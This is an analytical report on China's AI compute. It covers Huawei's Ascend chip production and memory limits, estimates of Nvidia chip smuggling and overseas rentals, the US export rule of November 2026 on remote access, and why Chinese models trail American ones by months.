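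Epoch AI's figures for late 2024 and 2025 come to about 300,000 of the single-die 910B and 610,000 of the two-die 910C, which together need about 1.5 million dies. Epoch AI expects another 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would need 860,000 more. If most of the three million TSMC dies worked, they could supply all of these chips, so the 950 may be the first AI chip that SMIC has had to make for Huawei in very large numbers.

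Huawei's plans for 2028 also look less impressive given SMIC's capacity. The 970 should be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's N+4 process can account for only a factor of 1.2. Unless Huawei's designs improve a great deal, most of the remaining gain has to come from putting roughly three times as much processor silicon into each chip. A wafer would then yield about a third as many 970s as 950s, so total computing power wouldn't necessarily grow as fast as the speed of each chip.

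Huawei's longer-term plan relies on LogicFolding, its name for stacking two layers of processor circuits. Its 2026 phone chip already uses the technique, with a reported 54 percent gain in density. Its first AI chip to do so, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030. The later date for AI chips makes sense because both layers have to work, and larger dies are more likely to contain defects. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, half of all two-layer stacks of phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

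### How much will Huawei produce?

Epoch AI based its estimate for 2026 on the memory available. It expected 750,000 Ascend 950PRs using memory other than HBM, 430,000 older 910Cs using stockpiled foreign HBM, 240,000 Ascend 950DTs using Chinese HBM, and another 80,000 950DTs using smuggled HBM, a figure it calls highly speculative. The total of 1.5 million matches the number of Ascend chips that Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

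Another Journal article, by Josh Chin and reprinted in the Hindustan Times, gives a figure of about 750,000 for Huawei's latest chip. This evidently counts only the 950PR, which makes up half of the larger number.

The other estimates use different units, so the table converts them to H100-equivalents. One 910C counts as 0.76 H100s and one 950 as 0.5. The Institute for Progress measured output in B300-equivalents and treated five 910Cs as one B300, so each of its units equals 3.8 H100s.

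| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | H100-equivalents | Share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | under 4 percent of Nvidia | Huawei uses up its foreign memory |
| McGuire, generous case, December 2025 | 2 million | about 1.3 million | 4 percent of Nvidia | twice the middle case |
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million | about 630,000 | under 3 percent of Nvidia | the high end of public estimates |
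| Institute for Progress, October 2025 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | about 240,000 to 610,000 | 1 to 2 percent of American output | SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg projections |
| Huawei's reported plan, latest chip only | 750,000 | about 380,000 | under 2 percent of Nvidia | the plan succeeds |

Epoch AI and McGuire both mention 4 percent, partly by coincidence. McGuire reached it by assuming more Huawei chips than he thought likely and a larger output from Nvidia. Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.5 million is well above McGuire's middle case and above anything the Institute for Progress considered.

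Earlier forecasts of Huawei's production were far too low. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's generous case for 2025 was 800,000, which he chose because it was twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei actually produced about 800,000. If Epoch AI's figure for 2026 were also too low by a factor of four, Huawei would reach about 15 percent of Nvidia's output. That would be a serious error, but much of the unexpected output in 2025 depended on foreign parts that Huawei will find harder to get again.

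Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that all the other Chinese designers together made about half as many chips as Huawei, according to the Institute for Progress. Increasing Epoch AI's figure for Huawei by half brings the Chinese total to a little under 6 percent of Nvidia's.

The forecast that Huawei will produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 counts only chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Counted the same way, Huawei's share in 2026 is about half a percent, so it would roughly double in two years. In 2028 Huawei would produce about one million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. The share falls from 4 percent to 1 percent only if the 2026 figure includes chips with foreign or slower memory and the 2028 figure excludes them. If Huawei kept making 750,000 chips a year without HBM, they would add less than half a percentage point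 to its 2028 share.

The main obstacle changes over those two years. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and its chips can do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so the overall gap is almost 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold, but Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so the overall gap will still be about 100-fold.

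Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic speed for running finished models. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output, measured by memory bandwidth, to rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. Relying on Huawei's chips is therefore less of a handicap for serving users than for training models.

Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going into HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

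### Taking the home market while falling behind

UBS, a Swiss bank, estimates that Chinese firms could supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, estimates that Huawei had about a fifth of the market in 2025, while IDC, a market research firm, puts Huawei's share at 28 percent and Nvidia's at 34 percent. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, says that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but he gave no sales figures.

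Forecasts like UBS's project Chinese firms' share of the chips that Chinese customers buy, and export controls shrink that total. The share can therefore rise without China catching up. Suppose Chinese customers bought 100 units of compute in 2025, 40 from Chinese firms and 60 from foreign ones. If Chinese firms double their output to 80 units by 2028 and foreign sales fall to 9, the Chinese share rises to 90 percent, but the country buys only 89 units a year. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia's annual output would more than quadruple.

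Beijing can raise the domestic share in the same way, and has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to make companies use local chips. The Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the American rule allowing H200 sales to China could let in up to a million of the chips. On Epoch AI's figures, that would be more compute than Huawei's entire production in 2026. Blocking the imports increases Huawei's market share but leaves Chinese laboratories with less compute.

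UBS may well be right. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, by Futurum's count, and Xu says that demand at home already exceeds what Huawei can make. Those sales will pay for research and give Chinese engineers experience. But they won't close the gap in compute in the next few years, the period that matters for a slowdown.

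### Joining many weak chips together

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, so designers try to put as many as possible on one very fast network.

Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins more than five times as many, with 384 Ascend 910Cs spread over 16 cabinets and linked by optical cable. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 1.8 times that of 72 Nvidia B200s, based on the chip speeds that Blablová and Rahman list. According to the Institute for Progress, CloudMatrix uses 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's best Blackwell servers for the same work, so the whole system draws roughly four times as much power as Nvidia's.

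China has enough electricity to run its AI chips. Feng's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang warns Huawei chips for DeepSeek AI models* reports that Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that abundant energy and a large pool of researchers could let China catch up even with inferior chips. If each H100-equivalent drew as much power as at Huawei's Horinger data centre, Huawei's whole output for 2026 would need under 2 gigawatts, about as much as eleven such sites. China has several times America's generating capacity.

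But Huang overlooks the binding constraint, which is the number of chips China can make. Electricity can power weak chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of them. Matching Colossus 2, which has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, would take about 2.4 million Ascend 950s. Huawei will make fewer than 1.1 million in 2026, most of them the version with slow memory.

Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD is meant to connect 8,192 chips, too many for Huawei to let every chip send data to any other at full speed. Nvidia's 72-chip system and the CloudMatrix can both do this, though the CloudMatrix's full speed is lower. Huawei instead connects these chips in tiers: 64 in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Performance then depends on whether the software can keep most of the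 traffic local, and Huawei has not published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well the system works.

Such a system suits many recent models, which consist of a large number of specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip less to hold and calculate. The chips exchange very many tiny messages, so the bandwidth of each link matters less.

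Huawei is expected to build few such systems in any case. The 320,000 or so 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only about 39 SuperPoDs. Under his generous assumptions, McGuire calculated that Huawei would build about 600 SuperPoDs and just under 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would build nearly 300,000 comparable systems.

### DeepSeek as the test case

Chinese companies have trained models on Chinese chips for some time. iFlytek, a speech and AI company, reportedly trained one entirely on domestic hardware in January 2024. It is less clear whether a leading laboratory can train a model close to the frontier that way. DeepSeek has come closest to testing this, but most public information about its attempts is second-hand.

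DeepSeek's first attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips reportedly failed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help train the model, called R2, but the team could not complete a single training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, gives a milder account in which using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. The two accounts are compatible, and both suggest that software and the stability of large clusters were as much of a problem as chip speed.

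Running a finished model is easier than training one, because a fault interrupts a few answers instead of weeks of training. SemiAnalysis found that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western chips at the time. DeepSeek's next main model, V4, supported Ascend chips from the first day, and they were the main way to run it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered large numbers of Ascend chips within weeks. The only source for both statements about V4 is a reader's comment at ChinaTalk, so they deserve some caution. They are consistent with Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, which also reports that Chinese chips have begun to serve popular models.

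V5 is the more important test. Chin's unnamed sources say DeepSeek has been training it on Ascend chips. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the plan. Chin's sources say success would mean Chinese chips can handle frontier training at scale. That holds only if DeepSeek does most of the training on Ascend, including the long first stage, for which Chinese laboratories have mostly kept using Nvidia chips.

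Ascend chips have probably become easier to train on since the R2 attempt. DeepSeek's engineers have had time to learn the system, and Huawei can fix faults they find. But the newest hardware may have come too late for V5. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани*, which relies on an unidentified source, says Huawei is still testing its large 950DT training systems, with major deliveries due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If that is right, DeepSeek has probably had to train mostly on older or slower chips.

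Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, makes a rival claim that it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible, along with leaked remarks about Huawei's systems attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. If Meituan's chips were about as fast as the 910C, the cluster had the computing power of about 38,000 H100s. That is large by Chinese standards but about 3 percent of Colossus 2.

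Even a successful V5 would not give DeepSeek enough chips. Since mid-November the company has limited the length of documents that users can give its chatbot, and Chin's unnamed sources say it did so to free computing power for training.

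## How much computing power reaches Chinese developers in spite of the controls?

Smuggled chips and rented data centres give Chinese developers about 1.5 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, between a third and a half of their total compute. The lower figure is ChinaTalk's April 2026 count. The higher figure combines two estimates. IFP puts rented compute at 1 million H100-equivalents, or 22 percent of its total for China, and Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be another 14 percent of that total.

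IFP expects China to keep depending on American technology. According to ServerNews, IFP projects that chips designed in the United States will provide about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027, or 5.7 million H100-equivalents. If all the rented chips are American designs, about 2.8 million of those H100-equivalents would be in data centres abroad and 2.9 million inside China. The number inside China would be roughly three times what ChinaTalk counted there in April.

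Smuggling already breaks American law, so Washington can reduce it only by enforcing the law better. Most lawyers and companies thought renting computing power was legal until the Commerce Department issued a rule against it in November 2026.

### Smuggling

A smuggled chip usually leaves the legal supply chain when a company outside China buys it and passes it to brokers. Reselling it is legal inside China, so dealers there advertise openly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024 that found more than 70 distributors. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and one vendor told its reporter about a single order for 2,000 chips.

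Many of the known cases are small. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, lists a tender in which Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to run a container terminal by remote control. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes other routes that C4ADS traced, including shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia and purchases by shell companies that hide the real buyer. The university purchases and the Asian shipments total about $22 million. C4ADS counts only records that name the chips, so the real trade is larger.

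Two cases are much larger. In one, the Justice Department alleges that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. The only explicit figure prosecutors give for chips reaching China is $510 million worth in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion represents about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

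The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000, equivalent to 111,000 H100s, as an alleged diversion, though they could instead be in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the Commerce and Justice Departments have since confirmed a criminal investigation of the company.

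Supermicro and Megaspeed make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. Nearly nine-tenths of the documented smuggling therefore rests on allegations that nobody had proved in court when Epoch AI published the list. The cases that defendants have admitted are far smaller. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* recounts that Hao Global, a Houston company, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips from that case that it believes reached China.

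### From known cases to a total

Because most smuggling presumably goes undetected, Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from evidence of diversion (chips leaving the legal supply chain) and from evidence of resale (chips on sale in China). Every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from the list of allegations. A simplified version, using single numbers instead of ranges, shows how it works.

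1. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and allows that few or none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the others gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Epoch AI assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80 percent accurate, which reduces the figure to about 150,000.
3. It also assumes that about a quarter of all diversion becomes known. Dividing 150,000 by 0.25 gives about 600,000.

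Epoch AI's own simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that range comes from the last step, estimating how much diversion becomes known. The simplified calculation gives about 190,000 if 80 percent becomes known and 1.5 million if only 10 percent does. Epoch AI argues, sensibly, that smugglers are easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But its figure of a quarter rests partly on an analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

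The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which puts the total number of smuggled chips at nearly 150,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, the full model's median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

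Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The result is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is closer to the resale estimate despite the weighting, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, and a high draw from either one raises the average.

Averaging also raised the bottom of the range above the bottom of either estimate's range, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The narrower range would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent. But Supermicro's servers also appear in the Financial Times' reporting on the Chinese black market, and Epoch AI can't tell to what extent both estimates are based on the same chips.

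The resale method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 working paper by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used that result as the starting point for its own estimate.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years | 90 percent range for both years |
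|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 | none | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | from Grunewald and Fist | 216,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree more about which chips were smuggled than about how many. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, so it counts the average smuggled chip as 1.7 H100s, while ChinaTalk counts it as 1.4. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the chip Chinese buyers wanted most, which supports Epoch AI's view. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because all three depend on the same guesses about dealers.

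### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents compute signs a contract with a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and sends its data and code there. It then trains or runs its models on Nvidia processors that someone else owns, without ever receiving a chip.

ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that rentals provide about a fifth of China's compute. In April it had put the share at more than a third. The share fell because ChinaTalk's new model has a much larger total for China, and the amount of rented compute actually rose, from about 1 million H100-equivalents to roughly 1.2 million. (If 1.2 million is a fifth, the total is about 6 million, which is more than twice the April count. ChinaTalk describes the new numbers as illustrative.)

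Rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute, but they matter disproportionately because data centres abroad put them in the large clusters that frontier training needs. Among clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the rented share is a third. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips. Those laboratories could only have rented the chips or bought them from smugglers.

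Most of this compute is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Three sites there hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants, and most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. ChinaTalk calculates that the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. The tenants' identities are partly inferred. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69 percent of its revenue from an unnamed company "with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance.

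Chinese companies can also rent chips in the United States. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by more than 60 percent. The figure shows what is possible and is not a count of actual rentals.

### Why renting was thought to be legal

American export rules apply to goods, software and technology sent abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that cloud companies fall outside the rules because they send their customers none of these, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide to the new rule by the law firm WilmerHale.

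In October 2023 BIS barred companies from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. In May 2025 it warned suppliers that training AI models for Chinese clients could be a sign of weapons or military-intelligence work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It did not forbid ordinary commercial training, and data centre operators concluded that they could rent chips to Chinese clients for that purpose. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

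BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered rentals, which would mean that companies renting chips to Chinese customers have been breaking the law for three years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes such claims about past data centres as contestable. BIS's claim is also harder to defend because the bureau, as WilmerHale notes, had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently thinking it needed new powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, reported in May that the House had passed the bill a second time after an earlier version stalled in the Senate. Industry groups and foreign governments objected to giving the US government such wide authority over a service that crosses borders. A data centre company that challenged the new rule in court would probably cite this history.

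### The rule of November 2026

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies at once, while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which is unusual for an agency to announce. WilmerHale sees the statement as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

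Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. That is far too few to train a frontier model, so the rule also covers large installations that only run models for users.

An operator can't easily stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's computing over several buildings, because BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one. Keeping all 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents under the threshold would take about 1,600 separate data centres. These might be usable for answering users' questions, but they would be useless for a large training run.

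The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre that bought its processors to serve Malaysian customers needs permission before renting them to a Chinese one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers access through an intermediary. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything.

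Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and will judge each case separately, but it has not said what criteria it will use. BIS could therefore tighten or loosen the policy considerably without changing the rule.

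To curb smuggling, the rule also requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even when there is no sign of a Chinese customer. Shipments to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them each month. The requirement could make it harder to smuggle chips through front companies, though smugglers could still avoid it by using an American company as a front.

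BIS also closed a route for chips that Chinese firms design themselves. Foundries and packaging companies, which assemble finished chips, could previously certify on their own that a Chinese customer's advanced chip was acceptable, but many of these customers will now need a licence. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to the Financial Times. Nobody outside the industry knows how many AI chips came through this route, and ChinaTalk leaves those chips out of its model.

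### Where the rule could leak

The biggest doubt concerns recommender systems, the software that ranks videos, products or advertisements for each user. A data centre needs no licence for compute that a Chinese company uses exclusively for commercial recommendation. ByteDance genuinely needs a great deal of compute for this, but the same processors can also train a language model. BIS would have to find out what a tenant in Johor is running, and it has few ways to do so. McGuire, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' study of Huawei, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading of the exemption would be "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

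The rule as published does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company that lost access to chips in Malaysia could try to rent some in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to correct this, which would matter a great deal if King's estimate is roughly right.

Intermediaries are a harder problem, because a Chinese laboratory can rent chips through a company that looks Singaporean or Malaysian and whose own customers nobody checks properly. In November Nvidia set its own limit, telling data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If DayOne's largest customer is ByteDance, DayOne is well over that limit. Even an operator that respects the limit could rent nearly half its chips to Chinese laboratories.

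All of this depends on enforcement by the Commerce Department, whose commitment is uncertain. ChinaTalk reports accusations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled an earlier crackdown on diverted chips. Still, when ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. The shipments would have roughly doubled China's overseas compute.

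### Chips already in China

No rule on exports or rentals can take back the chips already in China. ChinaTalk's April figures for legal imports and smuggled chips add up to about 912,000 H100-equivalents of foreign processors, mostly American. Some more have arrived legally since. Washington now licenses sales of the H200, and although Beijing discourages these purchases, it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. Two of these companies have asked for another 1.12 million H200s, so they evidently don't think they have enough.

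A working chip doesn't slow down with age, but it loses value as competitors install more and better ones. The combined peak speed of all the AI chips ever sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI figures in the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Smugglers may have brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time. If smuggling then stopped and the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, those chips would make up about 1.2 percent of it by the end of the year.

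How far an older chip lags behind a newer one depends on the task. IFP estimated that clusters of the newer Blackwell chips have only a 1.5-fold advantage over H200s in training, so a Chinese laboratory could build an equally capable training cluster from H200s for about 50 percent more money. For many kinds of inference (running a finished model), IFP found the two generations nearly equal, though Blackwell was up to five times better at the tasks that suit it most.

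Epoch AI's comparison is less favourable to old chips. It looked at agents, AI systems that work through long tasks and keep a large amount of text in memory, so memory and the links between chips matter as much as arithmetic. In its test case, each request involves about 262,000 tokens (word fragments) that the system has already read and about 1,000 new ones. In theory, one GB300, a Blackwell chip, does the work of eight H200s on this task, and Nvidia's next generation should multiply that advantage by another 2.2. When Epoch AI checked these figures with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the GB300 reached only about half its predicted output. If the H200 performed as predicted, the real advantage would be about four to one.

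A stockpile of H200s would therefore remain useful for training for several years, but would become a poor way to run agents much sooner. This matters in a race because laboratories increasingly use agents to speed up their own AI research. A slowdown could also keep old chips useful for longer. If American laboratories limited the compute they put into new models, they would benefit less from their newer hardware, and a Chinese laboratory with H200s would have a smaller gap to close.

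### Early effects

Some effects, such as spare capacity in Asian data centres, appeared within days of the rule. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. At the beginning of November, Oracle had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

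The operators seem to have acted before the law required it, since existing data centres had until February to apply for licences. Many must have worried about losing future deliveries from Nvidia or about BIS's claim that the old rentals were illegal too. The first weeks could therefore be a bad guide to the longer-term effect. Operators that are now turning Chinese customers away may take them back if BIS grants licences freely, or if the recommender exemption proves as wide as McGuire fears. Zhipu could also have had other reasons for its delays and used the chip shortage as an excuse.

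ChinaTalk calculates that by the end of 2028, China's largest clusters will reach a given level of compute a little over a month later for every 10 percent of China's rented compute that the rule stops. The six-month delay in its article's title corresponds to stopping about half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk expects the delay in the ability of Chinese models to be shorter than the delay in compute.

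Today's rentals supply about a third of the compute that ChinaTalk thinks China can use for frontier training. Stopping half of them would remove about 600,000 H100-equivalents, and the loss would grow, since IFP expected rentals to nearly triple by the end of 2027.

Smugglers would try to fill the gap. While Washington blocked the H20, from April to July 2025, dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of banned chips in China, according to the Financial Times. Smugglers may now also try to obtain idle Nvidia servers in Johor. But to replace half of the rented compute within a year, they would have to bring in 600,000 H100-equivalents on top of their usual trade. Epoch AI estimates that they brought in about 480,000 in all of 2025.

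## Why do Chinese models trail by months when the chip gap is so large?

Since 2023, every frontier model has been American, and Chinese developers have taken about seven months on average to match each advance, with a range of four to fourteen months. These findings come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Seven months seems surprisingly short, given that American companies may have 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals.

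The figure probably understates the American lead, because Epoch AI dates each model by its public release. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but released it only in April 2025, so for nearly four months the figure left out a model that OpenAI already had. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months to the American lead for this, based on its author's personal estimate.

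The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.6 points, with a range from 141 to 147. The American frontier rose by about 28 points between March 2023 and November 2025, and at that rate a six-point range equals about seven months of progress. The average over many models is more reliable than any single comparison.

### Turning chips into months

IFP has estimated how large the American lead would be if only compute mattered, and how much China narrows it by learning from American models. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both describe the estimate.

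1. IFP starts with its ratio of 16 to 1 between the leading laboratories of the two countries.
2. Each further step in ability has historically taken several times more compute, so what matters is how often the smaller stock has to double to equal the larger one. Sixteen is four doublings. From the historical record, IFP expects a 16-fold advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months, which works out at three and a quarter months per doubling.
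3. IFP then estimates that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, wins back about 6.5 of the 13 months. This equals two doublings, so distillation helps Chinese companies about as much as having four times as many chips would.
4. That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, very close to what Epoch AI observes.

The result depends heavily on the 16-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese compute. The table applies the same three and a quarter months per doubling to the other ratios.

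| American advantage | Lead expected from compute alone | Lead left if distillation is worth four times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1, leading laboratories | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 to 1, countries | about 10 months | about 4 months |
| 5 to 1, countries | about 7.5 months | about 1 month |
| 3.5 to 1, one laboratory on each side | about 6 months | none |

If the compute ratio were 5 to 1, compute alone would explain the observed lead. If it were 3.5 to 1, as Parrack estimates for individual laboratories, and distillation helped as much as IFP estimates, Chinese models should already be slightly ahead. They aren't, so at least one of those two estimates is wrong if this conversion rate is right.

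A longer true lead would also leave less for distillation to explain. If the two hidden months are real, China is nine months behind, and following American work has recovered only four of the expected 13 months. ChinaTalk nevertheless suspects that following is worth more than 6.5 months. Together with the hidden months, that would put an unaided China more than 15 months behind, which is further than IFP's compute ratio can account for. (ChinaTalk's own headline figure, 13 to 14 months, leaves the hidden months out.)

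### How distillation saves compute

Distillation saves compute mainly because laboratories now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. A model attempts a hard problem many times, and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. Most attempts fail, but all of them use compute. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can instead collect the successful solutions and train its model to imitate them.

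Followers can use a stronger model in other ways too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper by the Center for a New American Security, describes developers who have an American model clean their training data or grade the answers of the model they are training. Some answers take a very capable model to grade, such as a program translated into another programming language, where the grader must judge whether it still works. Using an American model also spares a Chinese laboratory's own chips, since the work runs in an American data centre.

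There is little evidence of how much compute all this saves. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train much smaller models. One of these models was trained on 800,000 examples, and its score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, examines the same experiments for signs that distillation saves compute. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the distilled models did as well as ordinary models that had used several times more compute in pre-training, the long first stage of training. On a set of mathematics problems, they matched ordinary models that had used at least a hundred times more. Ho finds the difference between the two results suspicious and thinks it reflects the tests more than distillation.

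A student model's performance also depends on its size. R1, which uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5 percent on GPQA. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. A laboratory that uses distillation therefore still has to train a large model.

Ho also considers Olmo 3, an American open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so he treats sixfold as an upper limit. He tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. IFP's fourfold figure is consistent with this, but so are twofold, which would recover about three months, and eightfold, which would recover almost ten.

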